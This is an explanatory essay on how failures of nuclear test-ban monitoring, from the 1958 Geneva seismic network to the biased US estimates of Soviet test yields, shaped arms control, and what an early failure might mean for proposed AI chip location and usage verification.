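# Did failed monitoring technologies discredit or improve arms control verification, and what would an early failure do to AI chip verification?

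## What does it mean for a monitoring technology to fail?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Verification is the process of judging whether the parties keep to those limits, using evidence from satellites, radar, seismometers, air samplers, cameras, seals and inspectors. All of these have weaknesses, and several have failed publicly. Legislators and researchers are now considering new technologies to monitor the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), so it matters again how those failures affected the instruments, the science behind them and the agreements that depended on them.

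In an arms control treaty, a government gives up some freedom to build or test weapons in return for its rival doing the same. The deal is pointless if the rival can cheat without being caught. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, each country usually assumes "as a cautious working hypothesis" that the others would cheat if they felt sure enough of getting away with it. Rivals therefore need verification more than friends do, and much of the value of a good system is that it deters cheating by making violations look too risky.

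How good the system has to be is harder to settle. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to a treaty that keeps each party on its own side of a river, which then freezes. Thin ice discourages crossing, but how thin it must be depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far bank. Better monitoring makes the ice thinner, the depth of the water represents the penalty for getting caught, and the far bank represents the gain from cheating. Two people can agree on how well a system detects cheating and still disagree about whether to sign the treaty, because they disagree about how tempted the rival is to cheat. A treaty's supporters may therefore consider an instrument adequate when its opponents consider it hopeless.

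### Data, verdict and response

In everyday speech, "verification" refers to the whole process, but specialists divide it into parts. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as political leaders' judgment of whether a party is complying. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, divides the process further into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

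For example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limits the yield of an underground nuclear weapon test, meaning the energy it releases, to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT (150 kilotons). Monitoring consists of recording the ground motion with distant seismometers. Analysts then use the recordings to estimate the yield, with a margin of error. In the evaluation, political leaders decide whether the estimate is evidence of a breach and whether a breach of that size matters. If they think it does, they have to choose a response, which may begin with only a request for an explanation. Woolf calls the evaluation an essentially political step because the data will almost always leave some uncertainty that analysis cannot remove.

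Governments try to keep these stages apart. Ifft notes that inspectors in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". In Washington, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a treaty goes to the Senate with a formal verification assessment from the State Department, and the intelligence agencies write a separate monitoring assessment if the Senate requests one. But public debate mixes the stages together. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, this happens because verification depends on secret intelligence and because its techniques are so complex that most people could not judge them even with full information. Since most people have to take someone else's word for what an instrument can do, its reputation can collapse or recover even when the instrument has not changed.

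A monitoring technology fails when it performs worse than its users had reason to expect, or when a weakness they knew about turns out to matter more than they had supposed. An estimate above a treaty limit is not a failure if the excess is within the method's known margin of error. If a country tested repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates would come out above the limit, whatever the method. The Office of Technology Assessment compared an estimate of 160 kilotons to a police radar reading of 58.7 miles per hour where the limit is 55, which would not lead to a ticket. By the same standard, an estimate would have to reach roughly 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation had probably occurred. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

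### Five kinds of failure

1. The method has too little sensitivity. In 1988 seismologists had no proven way to tell a muffled nuclear explosion of less than one or two kilotons from small earthquakes and mining blasts.
2. The users have the wrong calibration. A formula that fits explosions in Nevada exaggerates the yield of Soviet ones in Kazakhstan, where colder rock carries seismic waves more strongly.
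3. The system produces a false alarm, a report of a breach that did not happen. During the Cold War, as Ifft recalls, some people saw nuclear explosions in earthquakes and attacks on satellites in pipeline fires.
4. The system misses a violation. Until 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to sites that it had declared to international inspectors, a case that Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats at length.
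5. The equipment is open to deception or leaks secrets. A bomb in a large underground cavity may send out a low-frequency signal 70 times weaker than normal, and in the other direction, fear of espionage led the Soviet Union to reject inspections under its first nuclear arms limitation agreements with the United States.

The categories overlap. Low sensitivity, wrong calibration and vulnerable equipment are faults in the means of monitoring, while false alarms and missed violations are wrong conclusions that may or may not result from those faults. An analyst can raise a false alarm by misreading data from a working seismometer. Iraq's programme escaped notice largely because inspections at the time concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and better instruments at those facilities would not have been enough to find it.

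Calibration errors also differ from random scatter because they push every estimate in the same direction, as a thermometer with its zero in the wrong place misreads every temperature by the same amount. An error that makes a rival's tests look too big causes false alarms, while one that makes them look too small leaves room for real violations if the rival knows about it. Random scatter leaves much less room because the cheat cannot choose which way each error falls, as the Office of Technology Assessment showed. Suppose that estimates carry a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. The remaining 5 per cent is split between the two ends, so a 300-kiloton test has at most about a 2.5 per cent chance, or 1 in 40, of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less. Two such tests would both slip through about once in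 1,600 tries (40 × 40), and three about once in 64,000.

### Two hypotheses

One view, which may be called the discredit hypothesis, is that a visible failure does lasting harm. Most people cannot assess a monitoring technology themselves, so they would judge it by one memorable error. Opponents of an agreement would gain an argument that is easy to repeat, undecided legislators would become wary, and funders and negotiators would turn to other methods. People would then also lose confidence in agreements that rely on the technology.

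The spur hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite. Failure exposes a specific weakness and gives governments a reason to fix it. They then provide money, share data they had withheld, or grant inspectors powers they had refused. Baker interprets the Iraqi case this way, arguing that states responded to the discovery by substantially strengthening the inspection system.

If a failure discredited a monitoring method, we would expect legislators or negotiators who had been willing to rely on it to turn against it and give the failure as their reason, its budget to shrink, and later agreements to leave it out. Evidence that the failure spurred improvement would be new money, access or legal authority that arrived afterward, together with some record that the people who granted it had the failure in mind. Timing alone is weak evidence. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems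 followed weaker ones, which fits the idea that failures spur improvement but fits equally well with states slowly growing used to inspections.

A monitoring failure can get too much blame or too much credit for what follows it. An opponent who would have voted against a treaty anyway may cite a failure because it sounds more respectable than the real objection, and in that case the failure did not hurt the treaty. A method may improve for reasons unrelated to arms control. Seismology, for example, owes much of its progress to the study of earthquakes. A failure may also provoke almost no reaction. Writing around 2005, Ifft thought that the overzealous accusers of the Cold War had been replaced by governments reluctant to face inconvenient evidence at all.

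### Four outcomes that can diverge

A monitoring technology's failure can have at least four separate consequences, so whether the technology recovered is too coarse a question. Users may repair, replace or abandon the instrument. The research field may gain or lose money, people and data. The agreement in dispute at the time may survive, stall or collapse. Negotiators of later agreements may adopt the method, demand something more intrusive, or avoid the subject.

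A monitoring failure can lead to better science and still delay a treaty for many years or prevent it altogether. By 1988 the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had waited fourteen years for ratification, at least in part because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions well enough, even though seismologists had developed better methods in the meantime. It was not ratified until 1990.

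The split between the technology's performance and the treaty's fate is even wider for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force because too few of the required states have ratified it. Yet its preparatory organisation has built a network of some 300 sensor stations, spent about $100 million on verification in 2020 alone, and, as Baker records, detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether one judges the instruments or the treaty's legal status. Arms control can also continue after a monitoring method is dropped. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010 on long-range nuclear weapons, did not keep the permanent monitoring posts that earlier treaties had placed outside a few missile factories, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

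Timing is probably part of the explanation. Researchers can keep returning to a faulty method as long as they have funding, but a treaty needs a willing president, a willing rival and enough votes within the same few months. A repair that comes later may benefit only the next agreement.

### Why the question now concerns AI chips

AI chip verification means using features of AI chips, or checks on them, to show where the chips are or what they are used for. It is attractive because the largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and, in principle, query electronically. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three layers that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).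 They expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and attached devices until research advances substantially. A simpler task is to check only location, for instance by timing a signal's round trip between the chip and a trusted server. According to an interview by Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology assessed five categories of location check and found that only this ping-based method and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, though they saw serious limitations in the ping-based method.

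Smuggling has made the matter urgent. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but by one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit or arrange some way of detecting such diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department at most one year from enactment to impose the requirement. The chip industry's association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that staff of the chipmaker Nvidia privately told one of the bill's cosponsors that the company could do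 it. In November 2026 the bill was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared three chip-export measures to join that package. The main one would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Diplomacy provides a second reason. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made commitments on a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of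 military AI*, 2026). Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that, as in earlier arms control, restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also under restraint. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanisms for providing that confidence, which vary in maturity and still need research and testing. If governments adopt some of them before that work is complete, the first real test may take place in public.

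## What happened when the 1958 plan for monitoring a test ban proved too weak?

Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Fear of radioactive fallout had pushed both superpowers towards a ban, but the Soviet Union wanted to agree on it first, while the United States wanted a working control system first. President Eisenhower proposed technical talks to break the deadlock. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but then accepted. In seven weeks, this Conference of Experts produced a monitoring system design that both sides endorsed. Less than five months later, the United States told the Soviet Union that the system would not work as well as expected.

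### A network designed from one explosion

The experts could easily detect explosions in the air or the sea from their sound, radio waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The Western experts trusted only one method for telling the two apart, called "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make the ground first move down at some stations. Several stations have to record that first movement clearly, so a network needs more stations to identify smaller explosions.

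*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes three designs. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 posts, which the Soviet side would not consider. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed the compromise that both sides adopted: 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships.

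According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the experts expected this network to identify about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes as natural if they were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but only "a small percentage" of those as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. At the five-kiloton level, that left 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that could not be identified as natural, and inspectors might have to visit their sites. The conference publicly called the system "workable and effective", with "certain capabilities and limitations", and most people probably took this to mean that the problem was solved.

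The estimates for underground explosions depended mainly on Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada in September 1957. It was the only underground nuclear test for which anyone at the conference had data. The American experts argued at first that the Rainier records were too inconsistent to extrapolate from, but they still signed a report that extrapolated from them. James Fisk, the head of their delegation, could not get an answer from Washington on whether Penney's network carried an acceptable risk. Jacobson and Stein point out that a mistake in an internationally agreed document is a different matter from a mistake in a scientific paper.

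### New data and a large hole

In the weeks before treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, all three nuclear powers hurried through a series of tests. The American series included eight underground explosions, but only Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons) produced enough seismic data to check the network's capability. After studying these data, US seismologists decided that they had overestimated Rainier's seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of its size based on ground motion, and lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. The seven stations that recorded Rainier had given unusually high readings, and the analysts had disregarded three others in the same area that recorded nothing.

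That change was well within the margin of error, which was 0.4 either way, but small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones. If an explosion of a given yield makes a weaker signal, there are many more earthquakes that resemble it. The seismologists also concluded that first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be reliable, and not twice as strong. Jacobson and Stein reproduce estimates by the Berkner panel, a group of scientists whom the White House asked to look for remedies:

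| Unidentified continental earthquakes a year, worldwide | As strong as 5 kilotons or more | 10 kilotons or more | 20 kilotons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Same network, new data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Network improved with existing technology | 300 | 40 | 15 |

These numbers help reconcile two accounts of how far the plan fell short. The American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the network's threshold was nearer to 20 kilotons than 5. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a later history, says that the smallest identifiable explosion was about twice as large as the experts had thought. The number of doubtful earthquakes falls back into the 1958 range only at 20 kilotons with the original equipment, but at 10 with the improvements.

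The second blow came from a deliberate search for ways to evade the Geneva network. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, firmly opposed a test ban and asked scientists there and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how a violator might avoid detection. Albert Latter of RAND found the best answer shortly before a meeting with the President's science advisers in January 1959. An ordinary buried explosion permanently deforms the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the explosion takes place in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, so the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, had told the Geneva conference that such muffling would not work, but he accepted Latter's argument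 and later suggested that the factor might be as high as 700.

If a cavity muffled explosions by a factor of 300, a 300-kiloton test would look like a one-kiloton test. But muffling even 10 kilotons that much would require a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground, and many scientists doubted that anyone could dig it. Experiments with chemical explosives in early 1960 generally supported the theory, though the reduction was less than a factor of 300. The National Academies put the calculated reduction at a factor of 100 or more. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a nuclear explosion of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965, Richards and Zavales report, it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. A government that wanted to cheat would have had to dig a much larger cavity in secret.

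### Was it a pretext?

The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said the Western powers were using the new data to wreck the negotiations or to create openings for spies. For most of 1959, his government refused to discuss the data. It objected, among other things, that the American seismographs did not match the specifications agreed in 1958, although no existing station had instruments that did. The muffling theory offended Soviet officials even more. They asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get round it.

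The scientists finally debated the evidence in November and December 1959, and Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* shows that they reached very different conclusions from the same records. The Americans related magnitude (M) to yield in kilotons (Y) by the formula M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists excluded readings they considered unreliable, including those from distances at which the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves, and obtained M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. A one-kiloton explosion therefore had a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as such an explosion, while the Soviet estimate was only 3,000. Each scientist sided with his own country, even though the Americans included both Bethe and Latter, who disagreed about the ban. Barth found no evidence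 in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists were arguing in bad faith.

The charge of a pretext does not fit the seismic data well. Eisenhower was reportedly furious when he heard about them, and the first American and British diplomats briefed on them did not think them very significant. The Western delegates also had a good reason to disclose the data, because legislators would have been unlikely to approve a treaty if they later discovered that its negotiators had hidden such a problem. The charge is more plausible for the work on cavities, since Teller wanted a convincing case against the network, although the theory also convinced people who wanted the ban.

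The Soviet scientists were closer to the truth about how serious the problem was. Carl Romney, the US Air Force seismologist who led the analysis, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the number was approximately zero. Part of the difference came from methods developed after 1959. But Romney had also assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, when the modern figure is about 7,500, and he had underestimated a global network's ability to detect small events.

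### How opponents used the findings

According to the National Academies, test ban opponents in Congress and the executive branch treated the findings as conclusive proof that nobody could verify a full ban. Within days of the first announcement, Senator Albert Gore, who wanted the ban to cover only tests in the atmosphere, declared that "events have sustained my position". Later that month the press reported that the Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of nuclear weapons development, had recommended the same limit to Eisenhower.

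However, the new data seem to have given opponents of a test ban a better argument without changing many minds in the Senate. Gore had already proposed a partial ban in November 1958, before the government announced the data. Teller had argued in print in January 1958 that a test ban would be like Prohibition, with the bootleggers bound to win. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a leading supporter of a ban, remained optimistic about controls after studying the data.

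The weaknesses in the 1958 plan changed Eisenhower's negotiating position. In April 1959 he offered Khrushchev a choice between a full ban with stronger controls and a ban on atmospheric tests alone while work on the other problems continued. Khrushchev rejected the partial ban, saying the Americans would go on testing underground and in space.

Secrecy made the American debate worse. The government kept the muffling theory secret until December 1959, partly for fear of teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Jacobson and Stein note that critics therefore had to argue in public from the earthquake data, although the cavities worried them more, and that supporters could not answer the real objection. Even the Berkner panel reported only that muffling could weaken a signal "by a factor of ten or more", although its members had heard estimates of factors of 300 and 700.

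### The money that followed

The research money can be traced directly to the failure. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed Lloyd Berkner's panel in December 1958 to find out whether better equipment or new research could restore the network's lost capability. In March 1959 the panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. The panel thought these could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. It also proposed a two-year research programme, including test explosions, that would cost about $52.8 million.

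Before 1960, seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year in national support. Richards and Zavales say that the government then spent about $18 million a year on it, the amount the panel had recommended. Barth puts the increase in the early 1960s at more than thirtyfold. The money went into Vela Uniform, the part of the Defense Department's Project Vela that dealt with underground explosions. Seismologists had previously worked mostly with paper records that rarely left the institution that owned them. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States, which recorded continuously in a common format. The network's earthquake records also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

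Vela soon corrected some of the assumptions behind the gloomy forecasts. Researchers found that seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly. They also found that about 40 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year exceeded magnitude 4.75, not the 100 estimated earlier from 1932 and 1936 records.

First motion was a poor test because the waves often emerge so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell whether the ground first moved up or down. Seismologists replaced it by comparing two kinds of waves, since underground explosions are inefficient at producing the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface. A 1963 study examined more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. When other waves from the two were the same size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the strongest from any explosion. Richards and Zavales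 conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. With that network, they could have done about ten times better.

This is good evidence for the spur hypothesis, but the failure was not the only cause of the improvements in monitoring. The United States also needed information about foreign weapons tests, with or without a treaty. Richards and Zavales date the greatest improvements to the years after 1963, when seismologists had a steady supply of underground explosions to study. A full ban would have prevented most of those explosions.

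### From a full ban to a partial one

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which its experts believed was equivalent to about 20 kilotons. Stating the limit as a magnitude avoided the argument over how to convert magnitude into yield. The plan would have allowed about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union and called for joint research to lower the threshold. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and the research, on condition that both sides also refrained from smaller tests in the meantime. Eisenhower agreed to such a moratorium once they had signed a treaty and settled the number of inspections. (Magnitude 4.75 later proved to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so Khrushchev had accepted a much stricter limit than either side knew.)

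The leaders were due to meet in Paris in mid-May to discuss the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed when Eisenhower refused to condemn such flights. On 27 May Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union saw no need for seismic research on its territory, which ended the joint programme.

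President Kennedy revived the negotiations in 1961, and the number of inspections became the main public issue. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had suggested a fixed annual quota in 1959, because the Soviet government feared spying and would not accept an inspection after every suspicious tremor. The United States asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year in 1961, 8 to 10 in late 1962 and 7 in February 1963. The Soviet Union offered 3, withdrew the offer in November 1961, and offered 2 or 3 in December 1962.

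A misunderstanding made the last round worse. In October 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told a Soviet scientist that if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections, Washington could probably lower its own demand. Khrushchev apparently concluded that three would be enough, and by his own account he persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer them. He felt betrayed when the Americans held out for more. The two sides also disagreed about what to discuss first. The Americans wanted to settle how inspections would work, including the area a team could search, but the Soviet negotiators refused to discuss such details before agreeing on the number.

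In July 1963 Khrushchev again withdrew the inspection offer and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It contained no verification provisions, because each side could rely on its own equipment to detect such tests. The Senate approved it 80 to 19, after the US military chiefs obtained promises of an extensive underground testing programme and better monitoring. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

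### What cost the full ban?

Doubts about monitoring best explain the form of the 1963 treaty. It banned the tests that each side believed it could detect from outside the other's territory and left out underground tests, which had caused the monitoring problems since 1958. The doubts also convinced the Americans that inspections were necessary, and the Soviet government found inspections harder to accept than anything else.

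They do not explain why the two sides failed to compromise between three inspections a year and seven. Wiesner thought five would be adequate, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to settle for six. No seismological calculation showed that seven would be safe and five dangerous. According to the National Academies, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose five. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress, while Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering three. Even agreeing on a number might not have been enough, because the two sides had not settled how inspections would work.

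The U-2 incident probably mattered less for the full ban than its timing suggests. It ended the most promising talks of the Eisenhower years, but those talks concerned a threshold treaty with a temporary moratorium on smaller tests. Soviet and American scientists already disagreed about how long the joint research should last and whether it should include muffling experiments. Despite the incident, the same governments concluded a treaty three years later.

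Domestic opposition was probably the larger obstacle by 1963. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved the full ban the United States was proposing, even if the Soviet Union had accepted it. But that opposition was partly a result of the monitoring failure. Some opponents wanted to keep testing whatever the seismologists found, while others had heard experts explain in 1960 how hard it would be to find evidence of a secret test on the ground, and had concluded that inspections would almost never succeed. Better seismology might have won over some of this second group, but it came too late. The surface-wave study appeared in June 1963, a month before the negotiators in Moscow gave up on banning underground tests. Formal multilateral negotiations on a full ban, which led to the 1996 treaty, did not begin until 1994.

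## Why did the United States overestimate Soviet nuclear tests?

The partial test ban of 1963 let both superpowers keep testing underground at any size, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was meant to cap those tests at 150 kilotons. Seismic stations all over the world could easily detect an explosion that large and tell it from an earthquake, but to check compliance with the cap, seismologists also had to measure the explosion's size. For more than a decade the US government used a formula that overestimated the size of Soviet tests, and it accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the treaty.

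Verification had little to do with the choice of a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could respond, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because he had learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least that much. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

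### From ground motion to kilotons

Analysts estimate a yield in two steps. They first compute a magnitude from P waves, the compression waves that travel through the Earth and arrive before the others. At each station, they find the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, divide it by the duration of one wave cycle, and take the logarithm. They add a term for the distance from the explosion and average the results from many stations. Each additional unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion.

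The second step converts this magnitude into a yield, using explosions whose yields are already known:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

A and B are constants that analysts fit to the known explosions. The bias correction accounts for the difference between the site of those explosions and the site under observation. The US government classified its constants, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a version for large explosions in Nevada: log(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95. Rearranged into the form above, this gives A = 3.96 and B = 0.8. A 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada should therefore have a magnitude of about 5.7.

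Magnitude and yield are related logarithmically, so a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. Overstating the magnitude by 0.1 raises the estimate by about a third, and overstating it by 0.4 more than triples the estimate.

### The heat under Nevada

Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the movement of the North American and Pacific plates is still deforming the crust. The rock deep under the test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through it. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that carries the waves well. An explosion there produces a stronger signal than one of the same size in Nevada, so an analyst who applies the Nevada formula will overestimate its size. The original formula also drew on French tests in the Sahara, but these could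 not reveal the problem because the rock deep under the Sahara is hot too.

In 1965, nine years before the treaty, an American test called LONGSHOT showed the size of the effect. The United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, where the deep rock is cooler than in Nevada. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. With Evernden and Marsh's constants, that ratio corresponds to a magnitude difference of about 0.46.

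Seismologists could also estimate the bias for the Soviet sites without knowing the yield of any Soviet test. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, largely bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions twice, once from P waves with the uncorrected Nevada formula and once from Rayleigh waves. The P-wave yields were three to four times larger. To make the two sets agree, they had to subtract about 0.35 from the P-wave magnitudes for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, and about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

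Hot rock slows P waves as well as weakening them, so travel times provide a separate check. They also gave a bias of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, although a third method, based on the mix of frequencies in the waves, reportedly gave 0.35. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, explains part of the difference. The bias is 0.3 to 0.4 for explosions in the same type of rock, but 0.4 to 0.5 in practice, because the United States tested mostly in softer rock than the Soviet Union did.

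Suppose the Soviet Union explodes 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk and the true bias is 0.4. The magnitude will be 6.1 instead of 5.7. An analyst who makes no correction calculates 1.25 × 6.1 − 4.95 = 2.675, which is the logarithm of about 470 kilotons. Subtracting half the bias lowers the magnitude to 5.9 and the estimate to about 270 kilotons. Subtracting all of it gives 150. The table repeats the calculation for the range of bias values that seismologists proposed, using the correction of 0.2 that the government adopted in 1977.

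| True bias at the Soviet site | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with a correction of 0.2 | Estimate with the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 410 kilotons | 230 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 470 kilotons | 270 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 550 kilotons | 310 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

### Half a correction

Both governments began observing the limit at the end of March 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American network for monitoring test bans, then began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government strongly rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested.

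Accounts of the reason differ. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the low figure of 0.2 to caution, because the panel wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate a Soviet explosion. Evernden and Marsh say the government never explained why it chose 0.2 when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. They add that in the early 1970s the Defense Department had cleared the publication of studies demonstrating the bias. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls the correction political. It says the Carter White House did not want to challenge Moscow and ordered a new method that made the violations disappear by halving the estimates.

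A correction of 0.2 cuts an estimate nearly in half, but the physical evidence called for a larger cut. Caution probably best explains why the correction wasn't larger. A low correction makes sense for an intelligence agency that mainly fears missing a violation, but it is a poor basis for an accusation because it makes legal tests near the limit look illegal. Successive administrations used the same cautious estimates both to watch for violations and to accuse the Soviet Union of them.

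The government later raised the correction several times as new evidence came in. It was still much too low in 1987, according to *Presidential Report to the Congress* by Hafemeister, who was then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. Between 1981 and 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

### The case that the Soviet Union was cheating

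The best argument for the charge compared Soviet tests with each other, so it did not depend on the bias. Waves from the same site pass through the same rock, so analysts can accurately compare the size of two tests there without knowing the yield of either. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect, but 6.2 in the years that followed. The Heritage Foundation estimated that the tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were at the limit, the later ones were at 300 kilotons. For the later tests to comply, the Soviet Union would have had to use less than half its allowance for almost three years, which the foundation found very hard to believe. It counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially over the limit, and argued that the new Soviet missiles carried warheads too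 powerful to deploy without larger tests.

The comparison between the earlier and later tests is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the Soviet Union tested up to the limit from the start. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty took effect. It also reported speculation that the Soviet Union had later moved its high-yield tests there from Novaya Zemlya, the site of its largest tests. The argument about missiles also has a gap, because both countries had almost two years between signing the treaty and observing it, and they used that time to test large warheads. In 1987 the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told senators that the United States had gathered enough data in that period for its own new missiles. He normally assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

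### What the seismologists found

*Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (Sykes and Cifuentes, 1984) recalculated the yields of the larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 and found that the seven largest were nearly identical, all close to 150 kilotons. Such similar yields are what one would expect from a country designing its tests to stay under a ceiling. According to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, people who believed the Soviet Union was cheating put these tests at 260 to 800 kilotons.

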